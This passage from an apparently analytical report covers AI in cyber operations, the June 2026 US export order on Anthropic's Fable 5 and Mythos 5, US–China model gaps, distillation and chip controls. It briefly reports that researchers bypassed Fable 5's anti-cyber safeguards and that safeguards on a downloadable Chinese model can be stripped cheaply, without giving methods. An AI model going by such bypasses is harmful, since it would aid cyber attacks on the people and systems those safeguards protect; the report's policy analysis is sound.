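If repairs were instant, the attacker's chance would be *a*/(*a* + *d*), and making both sides a hundred times faster would not change it. Suppose instead that each side needs ten years on average to find the flaw and the repair takes 71 days, as it did for PHP. The attacker's chance is then 51 per cent. If AI makes both sides a hundred times faster at searching but leaves the repair time unchanged, the chance rises to 93 per cent, because the attacker now needs about five weeks on average to find the flaw, while the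 repair still takes ten. Cutting the repair time to a week lowers the chance to 59 per cent.

If only the defender gets the faster AI, the attacker's chance falls to 3 per cent. This is the best argument for giving defenders a strong model before anyone else, even if attackers will have an equally good one a few months later. The calculation leaves out the work of building an exploit, which protected most PHP servers, but it also assumes that everyone installs the patch as soon as it exists.

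### Who gains

A short lead in AI can gain a country more in cyber operations than in most fields, because a spy who gets into a network during that lead can stay there after others have caught up. GTG-1002 may have done this by handing its access to other teams. The lead may last only months. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulation within about two months of Mythos Preview being announced, although the released version of Mythos Preview was better. The United States is best placed to benefit because its companies build the strongest models, but it also has a great many networks of its own to protect.

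Followers can rent much of the same capability, as GTG-1002 did, or search for flaws with cheap open-weight models. Renting works only until the supplier notices, and the supplier learns what the customer is after. AISI expects that access to the capabilities companies now control may spread over time. Followers are therefore disadvantaged mostly by getting these capabilities later, which matters because timing determines who gets into a system.

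Defenders in every country can benefit. The PHP fix was free, and a server in Kenya can run the same repaired version as one in California. American companies paid for much of the search, but the result is available worldwide, much like the published theorems. The benefit is smaller for organisations that run outdated software or have nobody to update it. Publishing a repair can even harm them, because attackers can learn from it what to look for on servers that have not installed it. AI could therefore widen the gap between countries that update their software quickly and those that do not, whether or not they have a frontier model.

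Over a longer period, defenders might also start to run out of flaws to fix. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in cURL after other AI tools had searched it, which is consistent with this. But cURL is just one program, and an unusually well-examined one, and software companies keep writing new code, much of it now with AI.

None of the three kinds of race fits very well. There is no finish line, and the public record does not show the matched rises in military spending that Wallace's test for an arms race requires. But the security dilemma is as severe here as anywhere, because the same search for flaws serves both attack and defence. A government that discovers a flaw must choose between reporting it, which protects its rivals along with its own citizens, and keeping it for spying, which leaves both exposed. The same choice arises with the cryptographic weaknesses that American companies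 have found. AI makes keeping a flaw secret less attractive, since a rival with a similar model may find it within weeks. Calif and OpenAI reported theirs on the same day.

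## The June 2026 export order: access to the strongest models by nationality

A country that rents AI from abroad can use it only as long as the supplier and the supplier's government allow it. For 18 days in June 2026, the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. Before the June order, American controls on AI had applied almost entirely to chips.

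### From 50 partners to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic had restricted access to its strongest model before the government did. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The aim was to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months.

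On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements and maintained software whose failure could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. These criteria favored a large software company over a small country's government, but countries without access could still install the repaired software.

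On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers then showed that people could bypass the safeguards. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

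Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some American companies, including the network equipment maker Cisco, also kept access to Mythos Preview.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it gave access to Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks, according to DW. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises the government expanded early access to future models.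 The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

### When using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

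The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to India unless the engineer is a US permanent resident. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. In the longer term, it would make it harder for American companies to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

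It is much less clear that using a model amounts to receiving its technology. A user sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but never sees the model's weights (its trained parameters). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which Commerce held that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

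Commerce could answer that access does give away some of the technology, because a foreign company might distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed in court. The deemed-export rule excludes programs in machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that certain answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyber weapons. That could justify blocking them, but to ban all use by foreigners, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

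The choice of legal grounds was also odd. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to a French hospital. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the worry about foreign spies, given what the models can do, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner. Commerce's head of export controls defended the order in Congress as "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later without settling whether it had the authority to issue it.

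Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but complained that a secret letter with no stated standard offered no such protection.

### Early access for the American government

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to test the cyber abilities of AI models through a classified process. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted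 partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence.

The government's 30 days come before the release to partners, so a foreign organisation that is not a partner could wait those 30 days and then for however long the partners have the model to themselves. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an earlier version would have given the government 90 days.

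In practice, the arrangement soon looked less voluntary. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group first and gave the government its members' names. The company called this a short-term step. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reports that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

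Officials reportedly settled the details of the framework in early August but did not publish them, so foreign governments cannot plan around them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Companies have their own reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts and help with security testing. But after June, any company thinking of refusing also had to consider that it might receive an export letter.

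### Who waited, and for how long

Of the bodies whose cases are public, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longest for access. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. A week after the export order, Anthropic told ENISA that it would not get access. ENISA had received Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Techzine reports that Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

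Britain began in a better position. Its testing institute, AISI, had helped to test Fable's safeguards. But in September Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, while giving access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first such omission and mentions British officials' fear of a "wider protectionist shift". Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic did it. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra about a week earlier.

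Later that month the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a British newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

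| Who waited | For what | From | Until | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users everywhere | Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Selected American organisations | Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June | 2 weeks |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | 9 June (first partners) | 10 September | 3 months |
| AISI | Mythos 5.1 before release | 1 September | Never | Missed the test |
| AISI | Other new American models before release | 24 September (request reported) | 11 October (reversal reported) | About 2½ weeks |

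The export order was in force for only about a fifth of ENISA's three-month wait, which continued for another ten weeks after Commerce lifted the order. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that officials were still working out how to use the model securely when Anthropic made its offer, so Europe may have caused some of the delay. But Anthropic was also still consulting the American government about which foreign partners to admit. Informal consultation can therefore delay foreigners for longer than a formal ban, and it is harder to challenge in court.

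### The argument for a permanent periphery

Anton Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that such delays could leave most of the world behind permanently. He counts 193 countries without a company that develops frontier AI. Their people would still get richer, but so much more slowly than people in the leading countries that they would lose nearly all economic and political influence. Leicht assumes that AI will keep improving and transform the economy, and that American developers will receive most of the profits.

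Leicht argues that American companies and officials have three reasons to limit foreign access: foreigners may distil the models, they may misuse them, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone who wants it. All three are reasons to favour trusted customers, and domestic ones when capacity is short. He reports that the first Glasswing list contained no foreign companies or governments, and that the government objected when Anthropic wanted to extend it, partly because compute was limited.

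By late May, a handful of American firms had been using the strongest model for two months. Leicht thinks a lag of that length, repeated with each new model, could "quickly compound" once models do more research and production. In his view, the lag matters most where AI models compete directly, as in cyber defence or financial trading. He also expects followers to fall further behind as computing costs rise, and thinks Chinese companies are becoming less willing to publish their models.

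Politics makes the position of these countries worse. If AI destroys jobs in America, American voters can demand that their government tax the AI companies and share out the money. German or Brazilian workers could lose their jobs to the same systems, but they can't vote in American elections, and their own governments can't tax most of the profits.

Leicht nevertheless advises against trying to become self-sufficient. A country that makes its firms buy a weaker domestic model raises their costs, and must then also protect them from foreign competitors. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they had to catch up with. He would rather countries offer sites, money and electricity for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, and specialise in things AI still needs, such as chipmaking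 machines or factories. They would also need labour markets like Denmark's, where people who lose a job can quickly retrain for another.

### How well the argument fits the summer of 2026

A constant delay does not compound by itself. Suppose AI makes two equal economies grow by 10 per cent a year, but the second starts two months late. The first will be 1.6 per cent larger, even after twenty years. Likewise, at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a country that always gets new models three months late can automate cyber tasks about 64 per cent as long as the leader can, in both 2026 and 2030.

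The gap grows only if the leader uses its head start to gain something the follower cannot recover. It might win customers who never switch back, or spend the extra profits on chips that produce the next lead. Sytsma's simulations of two economic blocs support this, since the length of the head start mattered little and the feedback from one lead to the next mattered a great deal. Leicht cites such feedback to explain why other countries cannot build their own champions, but it applies mostly to developers. A country that only uses AI could stay two months behind without ever falling further back.

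Glasswing partners mainly used their head start to repair software. But spies can gain a more lasting advantage from a short lead. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

There is little evidence that Americans get scarce capacity first. Anthropic rationed Fable 5 when it returned, but the limits depended on users' subscriptions, not their nationality. For the first week, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and afterwards they had to buy credits. Anthropic also has strong reasons to sell abroad. In one agreement, the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services will provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries.

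The same commercial interest helps explain why the order lasted such a short time. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry. A model with a mass market is hard to withhold from foreigners, who are a large part of that market. Commercial interest protects access to Mythos much less, because only a few hundred organisations use it and it earns its developer comparatively little. Leicht's fear is therefore more plausible for specialised models with military uses than for the general models that most firms and researchers need.

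Allied protests seem to have achieved little in June. An Emirati minister told Axios that partners should help to set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed", and G7 leaders discussed a scheme for trusted partners. But the reported conditions for lifting the order were promises by Anthropic, not concessions to allies. The EU and several European governments joined an American-led agreement on AI supply chains while they were still shut out of Mythos. Britain may have had more success in October, though the reports do not explain why the American government changed its mind.

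Access to other models reduced the harm. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could still use Claude Opus 4.8, and the EU had a special cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the beginning of July. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that OpenAI later also gave ENISA a newer cyber model and GPT-6 Astra. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months.

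These replacements were all American, however. A second American supplier protects a customer against a dispute between Washington and one company, but not against a policy that covers every American developer. The limited release of GPT-5.6 and the September request about British testing show that such a policy is possible.

The order also exposes a weakness in Leicht's remedy. Because the order applied by nationality, an American model running in a Norwegian data centre would have been as closed to Norwegians as one running in Virginia. Leicht thinks the United States would hesitate to break such a deal because the host country could threaten to cut off the electricity, but that threat would also endanger the investment the host had made to get access. The European Commission's plan of July 2026 instead seeks "structured mechanisms for secure access" and more capacity to evaluate models,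 according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

### China's draft controls

In October, four months after the American order, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but would not restrict foreigners from using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Commerce did almost the reverse when it stopped foreigners from using models whose weights never left Anthropic's computers.

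The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

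The effect on other countries depends on how officials use the licences. Little will change if they approve open-weight releases quickly, but if they delay the strongest models, the main alternative to American AI will fall further behind, as Leicht fears. Even then, neither government could switch off a Chinese model that someone abroad had already downloaded, though that person would need enough chips to run it and would have to make do with that version.

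The American and Chinese measures may not be moves in one race. Rivalry with China clearly influences American policy, and Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot", but the June order also shut out allies and Anthropic's own staff, and officials justified it by the danger of the models falling into the wrong hands. China gave misuse as a reason too, and its published explanation does not show that the draft was a reply to the American order. The security dilemma could still turn such precautions into a contest, because a rival cannot easily tell a rule against misuse from an attempt to keep the best technology at home.

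## China and the United States: how long a lead lasts

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. Within a week the American investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

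R1's low cost shocked people more than its quality. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Those chips were a slower version that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a fifth as much computation as training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and little more than a hundredth as much as training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released four weeks after R1. R1 and Grok 3 scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index, although the comparison favors R1 because the tested version of Grok 3 did not reason at length.

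Unlike the Soviet Union, which was first into space, DeepSeek had nearly caught up with something OpenAI had done four months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137), released in September 2024, and o1 (143), which followed in December. R1 mainly changed people's beliefs, since many Americans had assumed that export controls and a shortage of money would keep Chinese companies much further behind.

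### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, and American models have held first place on it since 2023. Up to the start of 2026, Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Newer estimates come from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, and Bloomberg Intelligence. 박 (2026) reports Artificial Analysis's October results in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate.

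| Measured by | Chinese models | Date | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models | June 2026 | 6 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 3 points |

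The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because of the choice of tests. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with equal weight for cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro came out about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, was far ahead. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

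On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. V4 Pro did much worse on two tests that are not public. It scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on rewriting programs in another language, and 46 to 79 on abstract reasoning. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance. A developer can train towards a public test, either deliberately or because the questions have leaked into its training data, so CAISI's figure is probably the better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls and has a stake in the result.

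Converting a gap in scores into months also requires choosing between two methods. The first measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's current score, and the second estimates how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. In April 2026 Moonshot AI, one of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, so the first method gives a gap of five months. The second gives nearly seven, because the best American model of April was almost 8 points ahead and the frontier had recently been advancing by 14 points a year. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), the source of Epoch AI's figure in the table, shows a similar difference. The average gap there was four months by the first method, but it was also 8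 points, or about seven months of progress.

Percentages are harder still to interpret. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 scored 1,679 for building web pages in July, while Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631. The scores come from Arena, a company that asks people to choose between two models' answers. If Arena's scale works like chess ratings, that 3 per cent lead means people would prefer Kimi K3's page about 57 times in 100. On a different scale, 3 per cent could mean a much larger or smaller preference. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to about 3 per cent, "the lowest on record", but Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) had reported a smaller gap in April, 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's annual survey of AI.

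Some people concluded from Kimi K3 that China had closed the gap with the United States. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as writing that China had "caught up". Results from Artificial Analysis (2026) gave this view some support, putting Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task.

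But Kimi K3 solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never took full control of a target in 41 attempts at building an exploit, while the best American models did so in 20. It finished AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished it six and seven times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, adds that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Kimi K3 was thus ahead at making web pages but well behind at breaking into computers, so a single number of months can't describe the gap between it and the American models.

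In cyber operations, where a short lead is worth most, the lag seems to have shrunk. AISI has put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cyber operations. They cite an American developer's finding in September that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu built exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

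A five-month lead is hardly shorter than a six-month one, and the bigger change was in access. Unlike Mythos Preview, Zhipu's model is free for anyone to download, and the committees say removing its safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Release dates also understate the American lead. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* points out that Anthropic had Mythos in February, two months before announcing it. The commenter guesses that Moonshot releases its models within a couple of weeks of finishing them. Counted from February, Zhipu was seven months behind in building exploits.

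### How followers catch up

A follower can catch up most easily by using published work. DeepSeek described its methods in a paper and released the weights of its R1 model, so American companies could learn from it too. People who change employers carry knowledge that never appears in papers. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist of the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025. Knowledge also spreads through theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies.

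Open weights let outsiders study, adapt and build on a model without repeating its training. The House committees found that American companies, from start-ups to the Fortune 500, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The best open model that runs on a home computer's graphics chip is a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A Chinese company that took the lead with an open-weight model would therefore find it even harder to keep that lead than an American company does with a closed one.

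The most heated argument is about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This saves a follower much of the work of finding out what a good answer looks like. It does not give the follower the stronger model's weights, the methods used to produce them or the chips to run the new model, and it can begin only once the follower can use the stronger model.

The House committees say that major Chinese developers used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and that "much" of China's apparent progress depends on this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation is a widely accepted technique that American companies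 have recast as theft and a threat to national security. Both descriptions can be true. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the American complaint is about the use of fake accounts and breaches of the suppliers' terms.

Distillation's contribution is harder to establish. If Chinese companies relied on it heavily, their models should be weakest where American models refuse to answer. The Decoder suggests this may explain why Kimi K3 was so poor at building exploits. Zhipu's September model fits the explanation less well because it was good at building them.

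The American response to distillation could lengthen China's lag. Fudan University lists a White House memorandum, bills in both chambers of Congress and a scheme through which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate their defences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also threatened sanctions. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing the crackdown on distillation and the chip controls.

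### Chips and money

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than those it had been selling there. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China an amount of AI computing power in 2026 that its own factories could not supply until 2028 at the earliest.

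In January 2026 the Chinese government told customs agents to stop H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. On 22 April US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had not sold any of the chips to China.

China's main alternative is Huawei, whose output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Its advantage in total computing power, the product of the two, therefore only halves, from about 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028.

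Those figures compare two companies. China also has other chipmakers, and its companies use many Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or are renting abroad, so its share of the world's compute is much larger than 1 per cent. In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of large AI clusters and China had about 15 per cent, although the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

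Newer figures suggest that the gap in computing power remains wide. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the American company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about 25 times the computing power of the Horinger site.

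American companies have more money too. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Anthropic, a much smaller company, was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by autumn 2026.

Chinese companies have far fewer chips, but their models are not years behind, partly because a follower can skip the leader's failed experiments. Training the best model also takes only part of a company's compute, and the rest goes to research and to customers. A chip shortage therefore first limits how many people can use a model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 because it had run short of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where a Chinese team reached a first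 major result within months but American companies produced far more major results.

Chinese developers also have to make Huawei's chips work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Export controls thus hold Chinese developers back, but so far they have limited the scale of Chinese AI more than the quality of its best models.

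### What a six-month delay costs

Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year makes it possible to put a rough price on arriving late. Over half a year the cost falls by the square root of 13:

1 / 13^(6/12) = 1 / √13 ≈ 0.28

A country six months behind therefore pays about 28 per cent of the leader's original price for the same ability. A country four months behind pays 43 per cent, and one eight months behind pays 18 per cent.

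Suppose a laboratory in the leading country spends $1 million on AI to search for a new drug. Six months later, a laboratory in the country behind it can run an equally good search for $280,000, or three and a half such searches for $1 million. Patients in the second country wait half a year longer but lose little else, and they may benefit from the first laboratory's discovery too. Since a drug takes years to test, a six-month delay at the start may hardly matter.

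The discount does not narrow the relative gap between the follower and the leader, because the leader can have it too. By the time the follower pays $280,000 for January's ability, the leader can buy it at the same price and also has July's ability. If the two countries are searching for flaws in each other's networks, the follower has cheaply bought a method that the leader has already used to repair its own.

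The figure of 28 per cent depends on an estimate of how fast prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other studies in which the annual fall ranges from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance. At those rates, the country six months behind would pay from 56 to 3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that this country has equally efficient chips, but China's domestic chips are less efficient. It also applies only to a fixed level of ability, and the newest abilities can cost more than earlier ones did. Artificial Analysis reports that Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output from Kimi K3, compared with $4 for its previous model.

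### Inventing AI and using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, which can improve almost every industry. He argues that the country that spreads these technologies most widely gains the most, whoever invented them, so he thinks it is wrong to judge national power by who has the best AI model. German companies led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States put computers to wider use.

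Ding attributes these outcomes largely to ordinary engineers. A few brilliant inventors can produce a new machine, but a country needs many competent people to adapt it to textile mills, farms and offices. On this account, a seven-month lead at the frontier would matter little, because new technology takes decades to spread.

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026) that the United States and China are competing along different paths. *Two Loops* (2026), a study from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, draws the same contrast. The leading American laboratories are betting that enormous computing power will yield transformative models, while China, partly because it lacks the chips, has concentrated on open models and on using AI across its economy. Its "AI Plus" programme covers factories, hospitals, schools and government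 offices. Each country could therefore be ahead on its own path.

This does not mean that China will win on Ding's terms. Ding has argued elsewhere that, contrary to the usual view, China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it beyond its leading firms and cities. A government programme shows what officials want factories to do, and download counts show only that people tried a model. Nobody has yet measured how much AI has raised each country's output, which is the comparison Ding's theory requires.

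Kahl's description fits the H200 episode better than a winner-take-all race does. A government that expected the winner to take everything within a few years would be unlikely to turn away the fastest chips on offer, whatever its longer-term intentions. But this is not quite ordinary commerce, since the United States is restricting sales to hold back China's industry, and China is restricting purchases to escape dependence on the United States.

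### If AI does the research

Ding's examples all involve technologies that could not improve themselves. A better machine tool helped people make other machines, but people still had to design those machines. If AI could do AI research, the most important user of a new model would be the company that built it, so a lead in invention would also be a lead in use. That company could keep the model to itself, which would stop rivals from distilling it.

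If AI progress speeds up, a country that stays seven months behind can trail by a larger margin in capability. On Epoch AI's index, models that do not reason have been improving by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag at that rate is a gap of 3.5 points. Since reasoning models arrived, the frontier as a whole has been improving by 14 points a year, which widens the gap to 8 points. If automated research quadrupled that rate, as in Sytsma's example, the gap would be 33 points. That is about the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI three years to achieve.

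The follower might also speed up, as DeepSeek did when it quickly built its own reasoning model. Even if a follower's models are a few months old, it can use them for research. By August 2026, METR had found no clear acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms.

The next speed-up could be different, mainly because of chips. DeepSeek could make up for weaker hardware with good researchers, and China has plenty of those. But if the researchers are copies of an AI model, a country with a fifth of the chips can run only about a fifth as many. Export controls, which have so far made China lose customers, could then also reduce the number of new ideas it produces.

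## Countries without frontier models: whether the gap widens or narrows

Most countries lack the chips that America and China have, and have no company that develops frontier models. Whether AI leaves them further behind depends on whether one measures their use of AI, the knowledge they produce with it, or their ability to build it. For example, a Kenyan clinic can use a model that nobody in Kenya could have built, and its doctors can use it every day without producing new knowledge. People who write about "the AI divide" often merge the three measures.

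### Where companies build AI and where people use it

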